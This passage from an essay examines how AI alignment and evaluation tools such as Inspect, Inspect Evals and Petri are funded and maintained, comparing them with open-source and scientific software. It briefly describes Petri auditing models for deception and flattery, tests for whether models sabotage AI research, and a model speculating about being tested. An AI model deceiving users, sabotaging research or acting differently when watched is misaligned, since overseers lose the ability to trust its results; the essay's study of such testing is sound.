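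The effect on the earlier calculation is large. Suppose five funders depend on one company's shares. In one year out of ten, the shares collapse and all five funders leave. In each of the other nine years, each funder has an independent 11.1 percent chance of leaving. Each funder's overall chance of leaving in a given year is still 20 percent, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2.

| Who pays for the tool | Chance of losing at least 60% of income | Chance of losing everything |
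|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent funders | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Five funders with a shared source of wealth | 11% | 10% |

If its five funders all depend on the same source of money, the tool is about 300 times as likely to lose all its funding as it would be if they were independent, even though each funder is just as reliable. A maintainer couldn't tell this by counting the names on the donor list.

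AI companies are now the most obvious source of money that the funders share. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, and EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. Some older funders are connected to AI companies too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic. The philanthropies of these four and the OpenAI Foundation account for about three quarters of the giving Manifund expects in 2026. Much of that money comes from sources other than AI companies, and some of the investors may have sold their shares, but a crash in AI companies would probably hurt most of the field's big funders at once.

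These shares can change quickly in price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and fell below their offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune.

AI companies' shares are likely to rise when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when alignment research is most urgent, so donors who hold them would have the most money when the field most needed it. This is a reasonable argument for this kind of funding as a way to support the field's total budget over many years. But a maintainer needs the same salary every month, and share prices can halve while models keep improving and users keep reporting bugs.

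### What a large donor can do that users can't

Concentrated funding also has an advantage. The large member in Mancur Olson's theory counts only its own benefit, so the laboratory in the earlier example wouldn't pay for a second half-time maintainer, but a philanthropist who counts everyone's benefit would. That donor could also support a library that costs more to maintain than its users gain from it, if better research protects enough people who don't use it.

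Scattered users would find this very hard to arrange, even if the total benefit were much larger. For a donor, the sums are tiny. A year of work at Meyer's 2025 rate would take 0.006 percent of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026.

Small grants have paid for several important tools. Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget to give away at their discretion, gave Neuronpedia its first $2,500, Joseph Bloom $25,000 that he used to release the SAELens library, and $190,000 for the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. Neuronpedia later found other funders. A grant can start a library, but it doesn't stop employers from hiring the library's author, and Bloom now works at the UK AI Security Institute.

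Donors can free ride on each other just as users do. If two donors want a library to survive, each would prefer the other to pay. To deal with this, Lightcone Commons has evaluators rank projects, lets funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator, and splits a project's cost among the funders who want to support it, in proportion to how much each is giving away. In the fund's tentative plan for its first round, Tallinn would give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million. If both wanted to pay for a $90,000 maintainer, Tallinn would contribute $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. Tallinn also made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from other funders, so they couldn't leave the round to him. Bob and Sally needed an arrangement like this to get their radio station. A handful of donors can negotiate one much more easily than thousands of companies can.

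A donor's attention may be scarcer than money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety. To spend $1 billion, each would have to place over $13 million, which leaves little time for a $60,000 library. Coefficient Giving made 232 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, although its smallest grants are as low as $12,000. Users can help without paying anything, by giving donors who don't use the software some evidence that it matters. For example, Callum McDougall wrote on TransformerLens's Manifund page that the library had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers.

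Grants to organisations have become much larger. Timaeus, a research group that studies how models develop during training, started with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant ever. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing targets.

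Manifund calculates that its original stake in Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regrants. The calculation treats a later donation like a rise in a share price, so it measures how well Timaeus raised money, which may not match how useful its research was.

The case shows that alignment groups don't always have to depend on a series of small grants. It is less relevant to a library with one maintainer, who couldn't hire people fast enough to use even a hundredth of that sum. The library could join a well-funded organisation, where its upkeep would be a small part of a large budget. It would then no longer need the kind of two-month grants TransformerLens has relied on, but the organisation could drop it when priorities changed, as Engine Yard did with its Ruby tools.

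### AI companies paying for tests of their own models

A bank that funds OpenSSL wants encryption that works, and so do its customers. An AI company that funds an evaluation framework needs accurate results to fix its models, but it would also like the published results to look good.

OpenAI has given $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, around a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute, which created the fund, also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects. This is believable because the fund had already started choosing projects when OpenAI contributed, has many other backers, and would keep about four fifths of its money if OpenAI withdrew.

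A funder could influence a tool through something as subtle as a default setting. For example, Vals AI's score for Claude Fable 5 was either 93 or 56 percent, depending on how Vals AI handled refused questions. Both methods are defensible, but a framework's developers have to pick one as the default, and a company that pays their salaries would obviously prefer the one that gives its models higher scores.

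Open code limits this problem because anyone can read the default, change it and rerun the test, so a company would find it hard to secretly bias a public framework for long. It could more easily influence which tools get built. For example, it might pay for a tool that measures whether models refuse dangerous requests but not for one that detects deception. The second tool might then never be built, leaving no code to inspect. Closed tests are vulnerable both to hidden bias and to this influence over what gets built.

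Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis, which aims to give away about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants can't raise the value of its own investments. The OpenAI Foundation would find this separation much harder, since its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. One of OpenAI's co-founders runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which covers model safety. By 1 November 2026, the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants that team had been finalising since June.

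A maintainer who refused money from AI companies and their shareholders would have to turn down much of the field's funding. Taking money from several unrelated sources is more realistic, and it protects the tool's independence as well as its income. If a company that provides a fifth of the budget threatens to leave, the maintainer can do without its money, but a maintainer who relies on one company for the whole budget may do what it wants without being threatened.

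## Evaluation software, where the comparison holds best

The comparison with open source holds best for evaluation software. AI companies, governments and ordinary software firms all need to test models, and most tests require only sending text to a model and reading its reply. Interpretability libraries, by contrast, have few users, need changes for every new architecture and don't work on closed models.

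### What Inspect does

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote *Inspect* for its own testing and made it open source in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* reports that Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, approved the release.

A test in *Inspect* has three parts. The dataset holds the questions, with correct answers or grading instructions. The solver determines what the model does with each question, from a single reply to a long task with tools. The scorer marks the result by comparing text or using another model as the grader.

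One example evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute uses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists developed to find out whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The evaluation prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A second model checks the result against the correct answer, "pantry". A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one name in the command.

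*Inspect* can also run agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where they can't damage the tester's machines, and it logs everything they do. These features aren't specific to alignment. Testing whether an agent deceives its user takes much the same software as testing whether a shop's agent can process a refund.

Within months of the release, more than 50 contributors had added to the framework. According to UK AISI, they included other countries' safety institutes, frontier laboratories and major safety groups. Many of these contributors probably made only small changes. One of the larger contributions came from Anthony Duong, who also maintains SAELens and Neuronpedia. He asked for a grant through Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, planned to spend two months on the work and spent seven.

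### Two organisations give up their own frameworks

Apollo Research had spent about a year on its own lightweight framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples through it. It then tried *Inspect* for three months and decided to retire its own code. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* is unusually frank about what this would cost:

- Apollo would have less say over the design. Its own framework put more emphasis on type safety, automatic checks that catch the wrong kind of data before a program runs.
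- A tool for everybody is more complicated than one built for a single team.
- New features would take longer, since outside maintainers have their own priorities.
- Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

In return, Apollo could stop solving problems that every testing group has, such as how to build a secure sandbox. It expected *Inspect* to gain features that would have taken its own staff months to write. It also hoped to exchange tests more easily, because converting them to a partner's framework had been painful.

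Apollo switched to *Inspect* from its own framework partly because *Inspect* was well maintained. JJ Allaire's team at the institute often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and it built many features by the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo was also confident that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. If the maintainers had been as overstretched as OpenSSL's, Apollo might well have kept its own framework. Besides leaving bugs unfixed, poor maintenance therefore gives each group a reason to keep building the same software separately.

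METR later made the same move. In 2023 it had built *Vivaria*, a web application for running agents on tasks. METR now recommends *Inspect* for new projects and is winding down work on new *Vivaria* features, though the code remains open and usable.

By January 2026 METR had also moved its best-known measurement, the time horizon, to *Inspect*. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) recalculated this for 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR changed its set of tasks at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the framework. It didn't redo all 33 of its earlier model estimates, partly because developers had withdrawn some models and partly because others would have needed major changes to the code that lets them use tools.

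AISI, Apollo and METR each maintained a framework for much the same job, the duplication that Olson's argument predicts for small groups. Two have now stopped maintaining their own, and both chose the free shared tool, as most companies do for web encryption.

### Inspect Evals runs short of hours

The framework is little use without tests to run on it. Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests, began as a joint project of AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. From January 2025 AISI paid Arcadia to manage it. When Arcadia sought funding on Manifund later that year, the collection had more than 90 evaluations. Its users included METR, the research organisation RAND, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the collection's copy.

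Most of the tests started as code that researchers wrote for a single paper. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the project converted them. A manager led groups of five to ten volunteers, who had five weeks to plan a conversion, write it and check one another's work. A converted test had to reproduce the published score to within 5 percent. Conversions fairly often missed this target because the original researchers hadn't reported settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

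Running a whole test can be expensive, so volunteers often checked a random sample, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20 percent of the questions. Suppose a model's true score is 80 percent and a volunteer checks 100 questions. The standard error is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

If the tolerance is 5 points, a perfectly faithful conversion will fail the check about one time in five, and a conversion whose fault lowers scores by 5 points will pass about half the time. Using a thousand questions would nearly eliminate the false alarms but cost ten times as much. Abbas and her colleagues recognised that small samples could miss important cases. They also had to repeat their manual checks whenever somebody updated a test.

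This work grew as more people used the collection. Arcadia asked AISI to increase the staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3.0. But AISI had budget constraints and the new contract had to include 20 percent value-added tax, so Arcadia had enough funding for only 1.2.

The project had promised to respond to proposed changes and bug reports within three days. Arcadia calculated from past records that keeping that promise four times out of five would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. These are presumably weekly figures, since 1.2 full-time people work about 45 hours a week. The estimate didn't allow for growing demand or for urgent requests from important users, who sometimes wanted an answer within a day.

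AISI's contract paid £53,000 for September to November. Arcadia asked donors for another $50,000 in bridge funding, which would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time staff. Arcadia warned that without the bridge funding, either most reviews and bug fixes would stop or the project would lose much of its management.

It got the money. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 as a Manifund regrantor, and Neel Nanda supplied the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

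This is very close to the open-source diagnosis. £90,000 a quarter is £360,000 a year, or about $486,000 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal. If an hour of a user's time is worth $60, the collection has to save its users 8,100 hours a year to justify that amount. If its only users were the 100 full-time equivalents that the field analysis counted in evaluations, each would need to save 81 hours, or two working weeks, compared with 12 hours for an interpretability library. But a volunteer gets five weeks, presumably part-time, to convert a single test, so anyone who needs several tests a year could plausibly save that much.

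The same analysis places half of those 100 people at AISI, the user that paid. AISI bought less upkeep than the project needed, as Olson would expect of a large member that shares the benefits with others. But donors filled the gap, so the episode supports the diagnosis more than the remedy. Arcadia mentioned no payments from METR, RAND or CAISI.

### When a dependency changes

Some of the maintenance is needed even when a test's questions and scoring rules haven't changed. Arcadia reported that evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0 of its software.

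Keeping the old version of a library for one test can cause problems for another. Python normally allows only one version of a library in an installation, so a package can't support both a test that needs version 3 and a newer test that needs version 4. For example, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the collection's release of 23 November, warns that one science test doesn't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14, because it needs a library that the package installs only on 3.12 and earlier.

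The risk adds up quickly. If each of 120 tests has a 2 percent chance of breaking in a given month, the chance that at least one breaks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹²⁰ ≈ 91 percent

A crash is obvious, but a changed library can also make a test behave differently without anyone noticing. A badly configured tool can make a model fail a task it is able to do, which in a test of dangerous abilities would make the model look safer than it is. Users told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust the collection's versions and ran their own checks, so several organisations were paying for the same work.

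### From one package to a register

The original arrangement didn't last, despite the bridge funding. By spring 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers concluded that keeping them all compatible and reliable in one package was "not sustainable". Since 8 May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, contributors have kept the code for new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to it. Users install each new evaluation separately, so updating one can't break another. The older evaluations remain in the package.

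The Inspect Evals maintainers had a common open-source problem and took their solution from ordinary open source. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, also began with one shared collection, which grew too large to manage. Its developers moved to a central index of packages that other people host.

The new arrangement reduces the central team's work partly by giving it to others. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, although users can see the results. Arcadia had presented the collection as an alternative to unmaintained research code scattered across separate repositories. New tests are now back in separate repositories, with a shared index, a template and a few minimum requirements. If a student takes a job elsewhere after writing a test, the test may decay as quickly as it would have before 2024, but the other tests won't be affected.

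Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for testing frontier AI, now maintains the collection. It accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload the logs that show them. It gives no reason in its notice of this policy, but reviewing changes took a large share of the maintainers' time in 2025, and coding agents have made changes much easier to produce.

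### Petri leaves Anthropic

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a different part of testing. A researcher writes a seed, a paragraph describing a situation. One model, the auditor, invents a user and a setting from the seed and holds a long conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can fake tool results and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

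In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the exercise very provisional and said that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. There is no evidence that anyone tilted the result, but a competitor could hardly be expected to accept it without question when the company that wrote and ran the test also came first.

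In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Anthropic compared this with its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Companies hesitate to build on something that a competitor controls, and open-source developers have long used foundations to reassure them.

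The parallel is weaker in two respects. First, a connection standard that favoured one company would inconvenience the others, but a test that favoured one company could lead people to trust an unsafe model. Second, the Linux Foundation gets money from many corporate members, while Anthropic's announcement doesn't name Meridian's funders. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Meridian relies on Anthropic for most of its budget, but a non-profit that did would have little independence in practice. Who funds Meridian therefore matters more to Petri's neutrality than Meridian's legal form.

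Petri's users also have to choose which models act as auditor and judge. The examples in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* use two Claude models for these roles and an OpenAI model as the target. Anyone can change this with a setting, and a careful tester would repeat the audit with another developer's model as judge. But moving the code to a non-profit did not remove any bias Claude may have toward answers like its own.

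Petri now runs on *Inspect*, and AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, helps Meridian develop it. On PyPI, the account of JJ Allaire, who led the original *Inspect* team, lists 15 projects, including *Inspect*, Inspect Evals and Petri. This only shows that his account can publish their releases, and other people write much of the code. Even so, tools that appear to belong to a government institute and two non-profits might depend heavily on one person, as OpenSSL did.

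### How the five premises fare

P1, that sharing a tool costs almost nothing, holds for the maintainers of all these tools. Running the tools does cost money. A full Petri audit, which covers more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours and incurs noticeable model fees. But whoever runs the audit pays those fees, so another thousand users would add nothing to Meridian's bill.

The evidence for P2, that rich users gain more than upkeep costs, is stronger here than for any other alignment tool. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Businesses outside the field have similar needs. AISI's *Evals* catalogue includes tests from the system-monitoring company Grafana and from dbt Labs, which makes tools for organising company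 data. *Inspect* can run both through a Meridian add-on for the Harbor format. Grafana's test has 63 tasks, such as finding the cause of a fault in a system's records. The catalogue also lists SWE-bench Verified twice, once from Inspect Evals and once from Harbor, so the move to shared tools hasn't ended duplication.

Venture capitalists see a market as well. *Why Lightspeed Backed This Agent Evaluation Startup's Back-to-Back Rounds* (Palazzolo) reports that Lightspeed backed two rounds in quick succession for Judgment Labs, a start-up that evaluates agents. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) stresses that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supported SWE-bench and ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, with grants rather than investments. Investors can expect a return from a company that charges its customers, but not from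 a test that anyone can download.

P3, that the tool stays useful for long enough, holds for the framework but less reliably for the tests. *Inspect* reaches most models through their developers' APIs, so it needs a connection for each provider rather than an adapter for each architecture. A researcher could write a test for GPT-4 in 2024 and run it on a current model by changing the model name, but the results would be informative only if the questions were still hard enough.

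P4, that anyone with the code can run the tool, mostly holds for evaluation software because it needs only text access to the model. Model developers can still restrict its use. Petri has an option that lets the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, but it is off by default because many frontier models no longer allow this. Meridian also warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which a thorough safety audit could easily do.

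P5, that anyone can inspect a tool and contribute to it, holds for *Inspect* and is now only half true of Inspect Evals, where everybody can read the code but few can change it. (Private tests of hazardous abilities remain an exception.)

The premises are mostly true here, so the usual incentive to free-ride applies. A bank, a regulator and an AI laboratory can all save months of work with the same free framework, and none of them has to pay for it. The remedy is also more practical than it is for an interpretability library, because a government already pays for upkeep by contract and many other users employ engineers who could help.

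Commercial users may not pay for the parts that alignment researchers care about most. A company with a customer-service agent wants reliable sandboxes, logs and scoring, but has much less reason to maintain a test for sabotage of AI research. Business money could therefore keep *Inspect* well maintained while some of the alignment tests that run on it deteriorate.

Even shared standards can depend on charity. Test results are hard to compare when nobody records the conditions, so the EvalEval Coalition designed a common format for them, which CAISI adopted. The coalition has 400 members, and its hosts include Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI. Founders Pledge describes a $63,000 philanthropic grant that is now paying the coalition to build a public dashboard of results for policymakers and researchers.

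### Independence from the companies under test

According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), policymakers increasingly turn to outside evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could insist on audits even without a legal requirement. More audits would mean more users for evaluation software and more reason to maintain it.

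They would also bring more scrutiny of who pays. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he argues that companies shouldn't grade their own homework. A neutral framework doesn't solve that problem by itself, since a company can run *Inspect* on its own model and decide which results to publish.

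The richest users of an evaluation tool are the companies whose models it tests, but money from other sources also attracts criticism. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of AI safety. Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, paid for the volunteer groups at Inspect Evals.

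The same goes for labour. An engineer who worked on Inspect Evals in 2025 planned to split his time between the project and contract work for Anthropic. This would be unremarkable in ordinary open source, and the field is too small to turn away everyone who has worked for an AI company.

Keeping evaluation software independent of the companies under test is fairly cheap. Suppose Inspect Evals needed $486,000 a year and decided that those companies could together provide at most a quarter of it. The project would have to find about $365,000 elsewhere. A contract at the rate AISI paid in late 2025 would cover roughly $286,000, leaving less than $80,000 for another government or a foundation to provide. The same rule would be far harder to follow for audits, which Anthropic and Accenture are funding on a much larger scale.

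## Scientific software and public works as alternative comparisons

Research software may be a better comparison for alignment tools than OpenSSL. Scientists in many fields also write free software for a few thousand colleagues, pay for it with grants and use it on instruments they don't control. If small user bases, fast obsolescence, restricted access, hazardous material and dependence on a few donors are normal in science, these five differences separate alignment tools from commercial open source but not from research software, and maintainers of alignment tools could learn more from astronomers than from web developers.

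### Research software and its funding

Research software is software that people use to produce, process or analyse results they intend to publish. This definition fits both TransformerLens and a program for cleaning up telescope images, and it is close to the one that *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses to search for research software. Open communities maintain some of this software. In other cases, according to *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019), developers work in private, publish the code with a paper and then abandon it.

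*Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise* (McCracken, Ruediger et al., 2026), an Ithaka S+R brief published in March, reports on a one-day workshop held in August 2025. In the morning, five groups of eight people chose the main problems, and in the afternoon they wrote mock grant proposals to solve them. The brief records the opinions of people who already cared about open source, so it can't show how common any of the problems are.

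Participants described year-to-year budgets, constant grant applications, and funders who pay for building software and adding features but not for "boring" maintenance. The brief concludes that most research software can't rely on grants forever.

Academic careers also discourage software maintenance. Universities reward papers, and doctoral students have to publish something new to get a degree, so a student who spends a year keeping a supervisor's library running may have little to show for it. Research software engineers, who combine programming with research training, could do this work as a job, but one participant called them expensive and hard to keep. Alignment researchers at companies and non-profits don't need doctorates to stay employed, but they probably also get more credit for a new result than for repairing a library.

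The workshop's ideas for steadier funding included government budget lines, membership dues from universities, and a public body like Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for open-source work from the federal budget. Several participants wanted funders to put a percentage of everything they award into an endowment. If Coefficient Giving contributed 2 percent of the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, the endowment would receive $20 million. At a 4 percent return, that would earn $800,000 a year, enough for almost nine maintainers at $90,000 each. The endowment would have to support the whole field rather than particular libraries, because it would last much longer than most alignment tools.

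Ithaka S+R calls most of the ideas for support from sources other than universities "highly aspirational". The participants also couldn't agree on a compelling reason for universities to pay. Scientists have had this problem longer than alignment researchers have, and they still haven't solved it.

### An astronomy library

Astropy is a free Python library that astronomers use to read and analyse their data. The American Astronomical Society (2026) represents over 8,500 astronomers, educators and students. That is about 14 times the 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, though it is only a rough guide to the size of astronomy because many astronomers in other countries aren't members. NumPy has nearly half a million public dependents, so by this rough comparison astronomy is much closer in size to alignment than to general scientific software.

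Astropy was neglected in much the same way as OpenSSL, although its users were scientists rather than banks. *The Astropy Problem* (2016) reports that most astronomers used the library, that volunteers did almost all the work, and that after five years the project was still "effectively unfunded".

Astropy's money has since come from a few large sources. NumFOCUS's *Astropy receives 900k grant from Moore Foundation* explains that the grant was meant to keep core maintainers who might otherwise leave and to set up the formal management that federal agencies require. According to the Astropy Project, the money for its fourth internal funding round came from a NASA grant. The Moore grant had helped Astropy become an organisation a government could fund, which is a more lasting benefit than another year of salaries.

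*Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts* (Price-Whelan, February 2026) reports that Astropy allocated $270,041.50 for the year and turned down good proposals. That is about $32 for each member of the American Astronomical Society. Alignment tools have few users even compared with those of a small science like astronomy, so the same rate applied to 600 alignment researchers would raise about $19,000, roughly a fifth of one maintainer's salary.

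Money didn't solve all of Astropy's problems, either. *The Astropy Project* (2022) reports that a single contributor maintained the code for FITS, astronomy's standard file format, and that the project was struggling to spend its new funding in ways that met its needs. Some of its engineers worked for research institutions and could leave without much notice. In the 2026 round, some of the high-priority work drew no applicants. A donor who invites proposals for alignment tools could have the same trouble, and might do better to decide which repairs matter and hire someone to make them.

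Astropy also gets help from the people who run telescopes. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs science operations for the James Webb Space Telescope, and STScI (2024) notes that many of Astropy's 45 voting members are its staff. An AI company could lend engineers to an interpretability library in the same way. But unlike STScI, the company would have a reason to hope for a particular finding, that its own models are safe.

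### How long research software lasts

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and their colleagues used language models to read the introductory files of about 350,000 public software projects and identified 18,247 scientific ones. They counted a project as abandoned if nobody had recorded a change to its code for six months, and 11,631 projects (64 percent) met that definition. The projects lasted 6.44 years on average, within a 15-year window.

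| Type of scientific code | Average life | Counterpart in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Written for one publication | 3.94 years | The code behind a single paper |
| Tools for one discipline | 6.52 years | TransformerLens |
| Infrastructure for many sciences | 7.44 years | NumPy, which both fields share |

Computer science projects had the shortest average life of any field, at 5.74 years, and mathematics projects the longest, at 7.91. Compared with twice as many non-scientific projects of similar size and age, the scientific projects were about 8 percent less likely to be abandoned at any given time. Scientific software is therefore not short-lived in general, so being scientific software doesn't explain why alignment tools go out of date so fast.

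These averages describe fairly successful projects, because the team included only those with more than 300 recorded changes, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. Those criteria exclude most code written for a paper and then abandoned. The team mentions an earlier study that included such code and found a median life of 15 days in computational science.

The number of abandoned projects also depends on how long a project must be inactive before it counts as abandoned. A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026), tried different limits on the same collection. The count fell from 18,030 with a one-month limit to 8,010 with a three-year limit. Almost 3,000 projects had resumed activity after a long gap. In a sample of 750 of these, the most common outcome was a recovery followed by another decline, so a new burst of activity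 is weak evidence that somebody has rescued a tool.

The tools in this research that most resemble alignment tools have done worse. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 tools for testing whether machine-learning models still work when their inputs are noisy or when someone is trying to fool them. In January 2026, only five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. The median time from a tool's first recorded change to inactivity was 3.39 years.

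This figure isn't directly comparable with the 6.44 years above, because one is a median and the other a mean, and the two teams selected projects differently. The sample is also small, and an inactive tool may still work. Still, the earlier cost example's guess of a useful life of about three years looks realistic for this kind of software. Much of the recorded upkeep went into keeping the tools compatible with other software. Requests about changes to programming interfaces stayed open longest, at 54 days on average.

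### A genomics tool and the data it left behind

*Challenges in funding and developing genomic software* lists 66 well-known genomics tools whose papers have each been cited at least 2,000 times, a level that about one scientific paper in 100,000 reaches. Researchers in fields from ecology to clinical genetics now use the tools.

TopHat was a widely used program for matching fragments of RNA to their places in a genome. Every version up to 2.1.1 saved the fragments it couldn't match in a file that other common programs couldn't read properly. *TopHat-Recondition* presents a separate program that repairs these files. Laboratories had already processed an enormous amount of data with the faulty versions, so correcting TopHat alone wouldn't have been enough.

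TopHat's developers later replaced it with a faster program, HISAT2, but the old data was still worth repairing because researchers can still use a tumour sample from 2012 to answer doctors' questions about cancer. Recordings of a language model's internal activity lose much of their value when people stop using that model, unless the same patterns appear in its successors. Geneticists and alignment researchers both have to replace their tools, but alignment researchers also have to start again with new models.

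### Telescope time

Astronomers often have good software but no access to the instrument they need. For the Webb telescope's fifth year of observations, STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026) reports that the institute approved 254 of 2,855 proposals and 8,009 of the 99,782 hours requested. For the sixth year, STScI (2026) offered up to 7,700 hours. STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* reports a later total of 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, 18 times the number available, which is consistent with the 7,700 hours offered.

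P4, the premise that anyone with the code can run the tool, is therefore false for most astronomers who want new Webb observations. Paying for better upkeep of Astropy wouldn't get them any more telescope time. Access to NDIF's shared processors is similarly limited, and its operators could have a committee choose among proposals, as is done for Webb.

The telescope is open to applicants from universities, companies and governments in any country, and a committee recommends proposals to the institute's director. But an AI company decides for itself which outsiders may study its closed model, and usually chooses a few organisations. Astronomers who don't get new observations can apply to work with archived ones. There is no comparable public archive of closed frontier models' internal activity, although a company could create one without releasing the models' parameters.

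### Pathogen data

Biologists are also arguing about how much to publish. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data, because someone could use it to train AI models that help make biological weapons. Most biological data would stay open.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but warns that its restrictions might have covered early experiments on which mutations helped the coronavirus enter human cells and escape antibodies. Scientists tracking new variants needed such results quickly. Such a system would therefore need a way to approve legitimate researchers within days during an emergency, and funding for the staff who do it.

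P5, the premise that anyone can inspect a tool and contribute to it, can therefore fail in biology for the same reason it does for tests of hazardous AI abilities. Alignment researchers have a second reason for secrecy, the risk that test answers leak into training data. Biologists don't face this risk, because publishing data about a virus doesn't change the virus.

### What remains unusual about alignment

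Science offers good precedents for small user bases, scarce instruments, hazardous data and reliance on a few funders. It is a weaker precedent for studying something that belongs to a company with an interest in the result. No company owns the stars, so astronomers have no owner who can stop them from observing or redact their findings. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted much of the evidence in METR's report.

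Medical researchers also study company property, since most new drugs belong to their manufacturers. But regulators can refuse to approve a drug until the manufacturer hands over its trial results. A drug's chemical formula also stays the same for decades, so a study that takes three years can still be useful to patients. By contrast, developers often replace a frontier model within months, and may withdraw it before outsiders finish checking the first results.

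Company ownership and rapid replacement of models compound each other as obstacles to outside research. Researchers could spend two years negotiating access if models lasted for ten, and they could start work on the day of release if companies published every model's parameters. When a model is closed and lasts a few months, even a short delay in access can make the research too late to affect how people use the model.

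### Real bridges

The title of Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges* suggests another possible comparison. She addressed the report to companies and foundations, which use bridges and pay taxes but leave the upkeep to governments. Much of the money raised for open source since then has come from gifts, which are more like the American Adopt-a-Highway programme. A local business pays for litter collection on a stretch of road and gets its name on a sign, but states don't rely on the programme to maintain their bridges.

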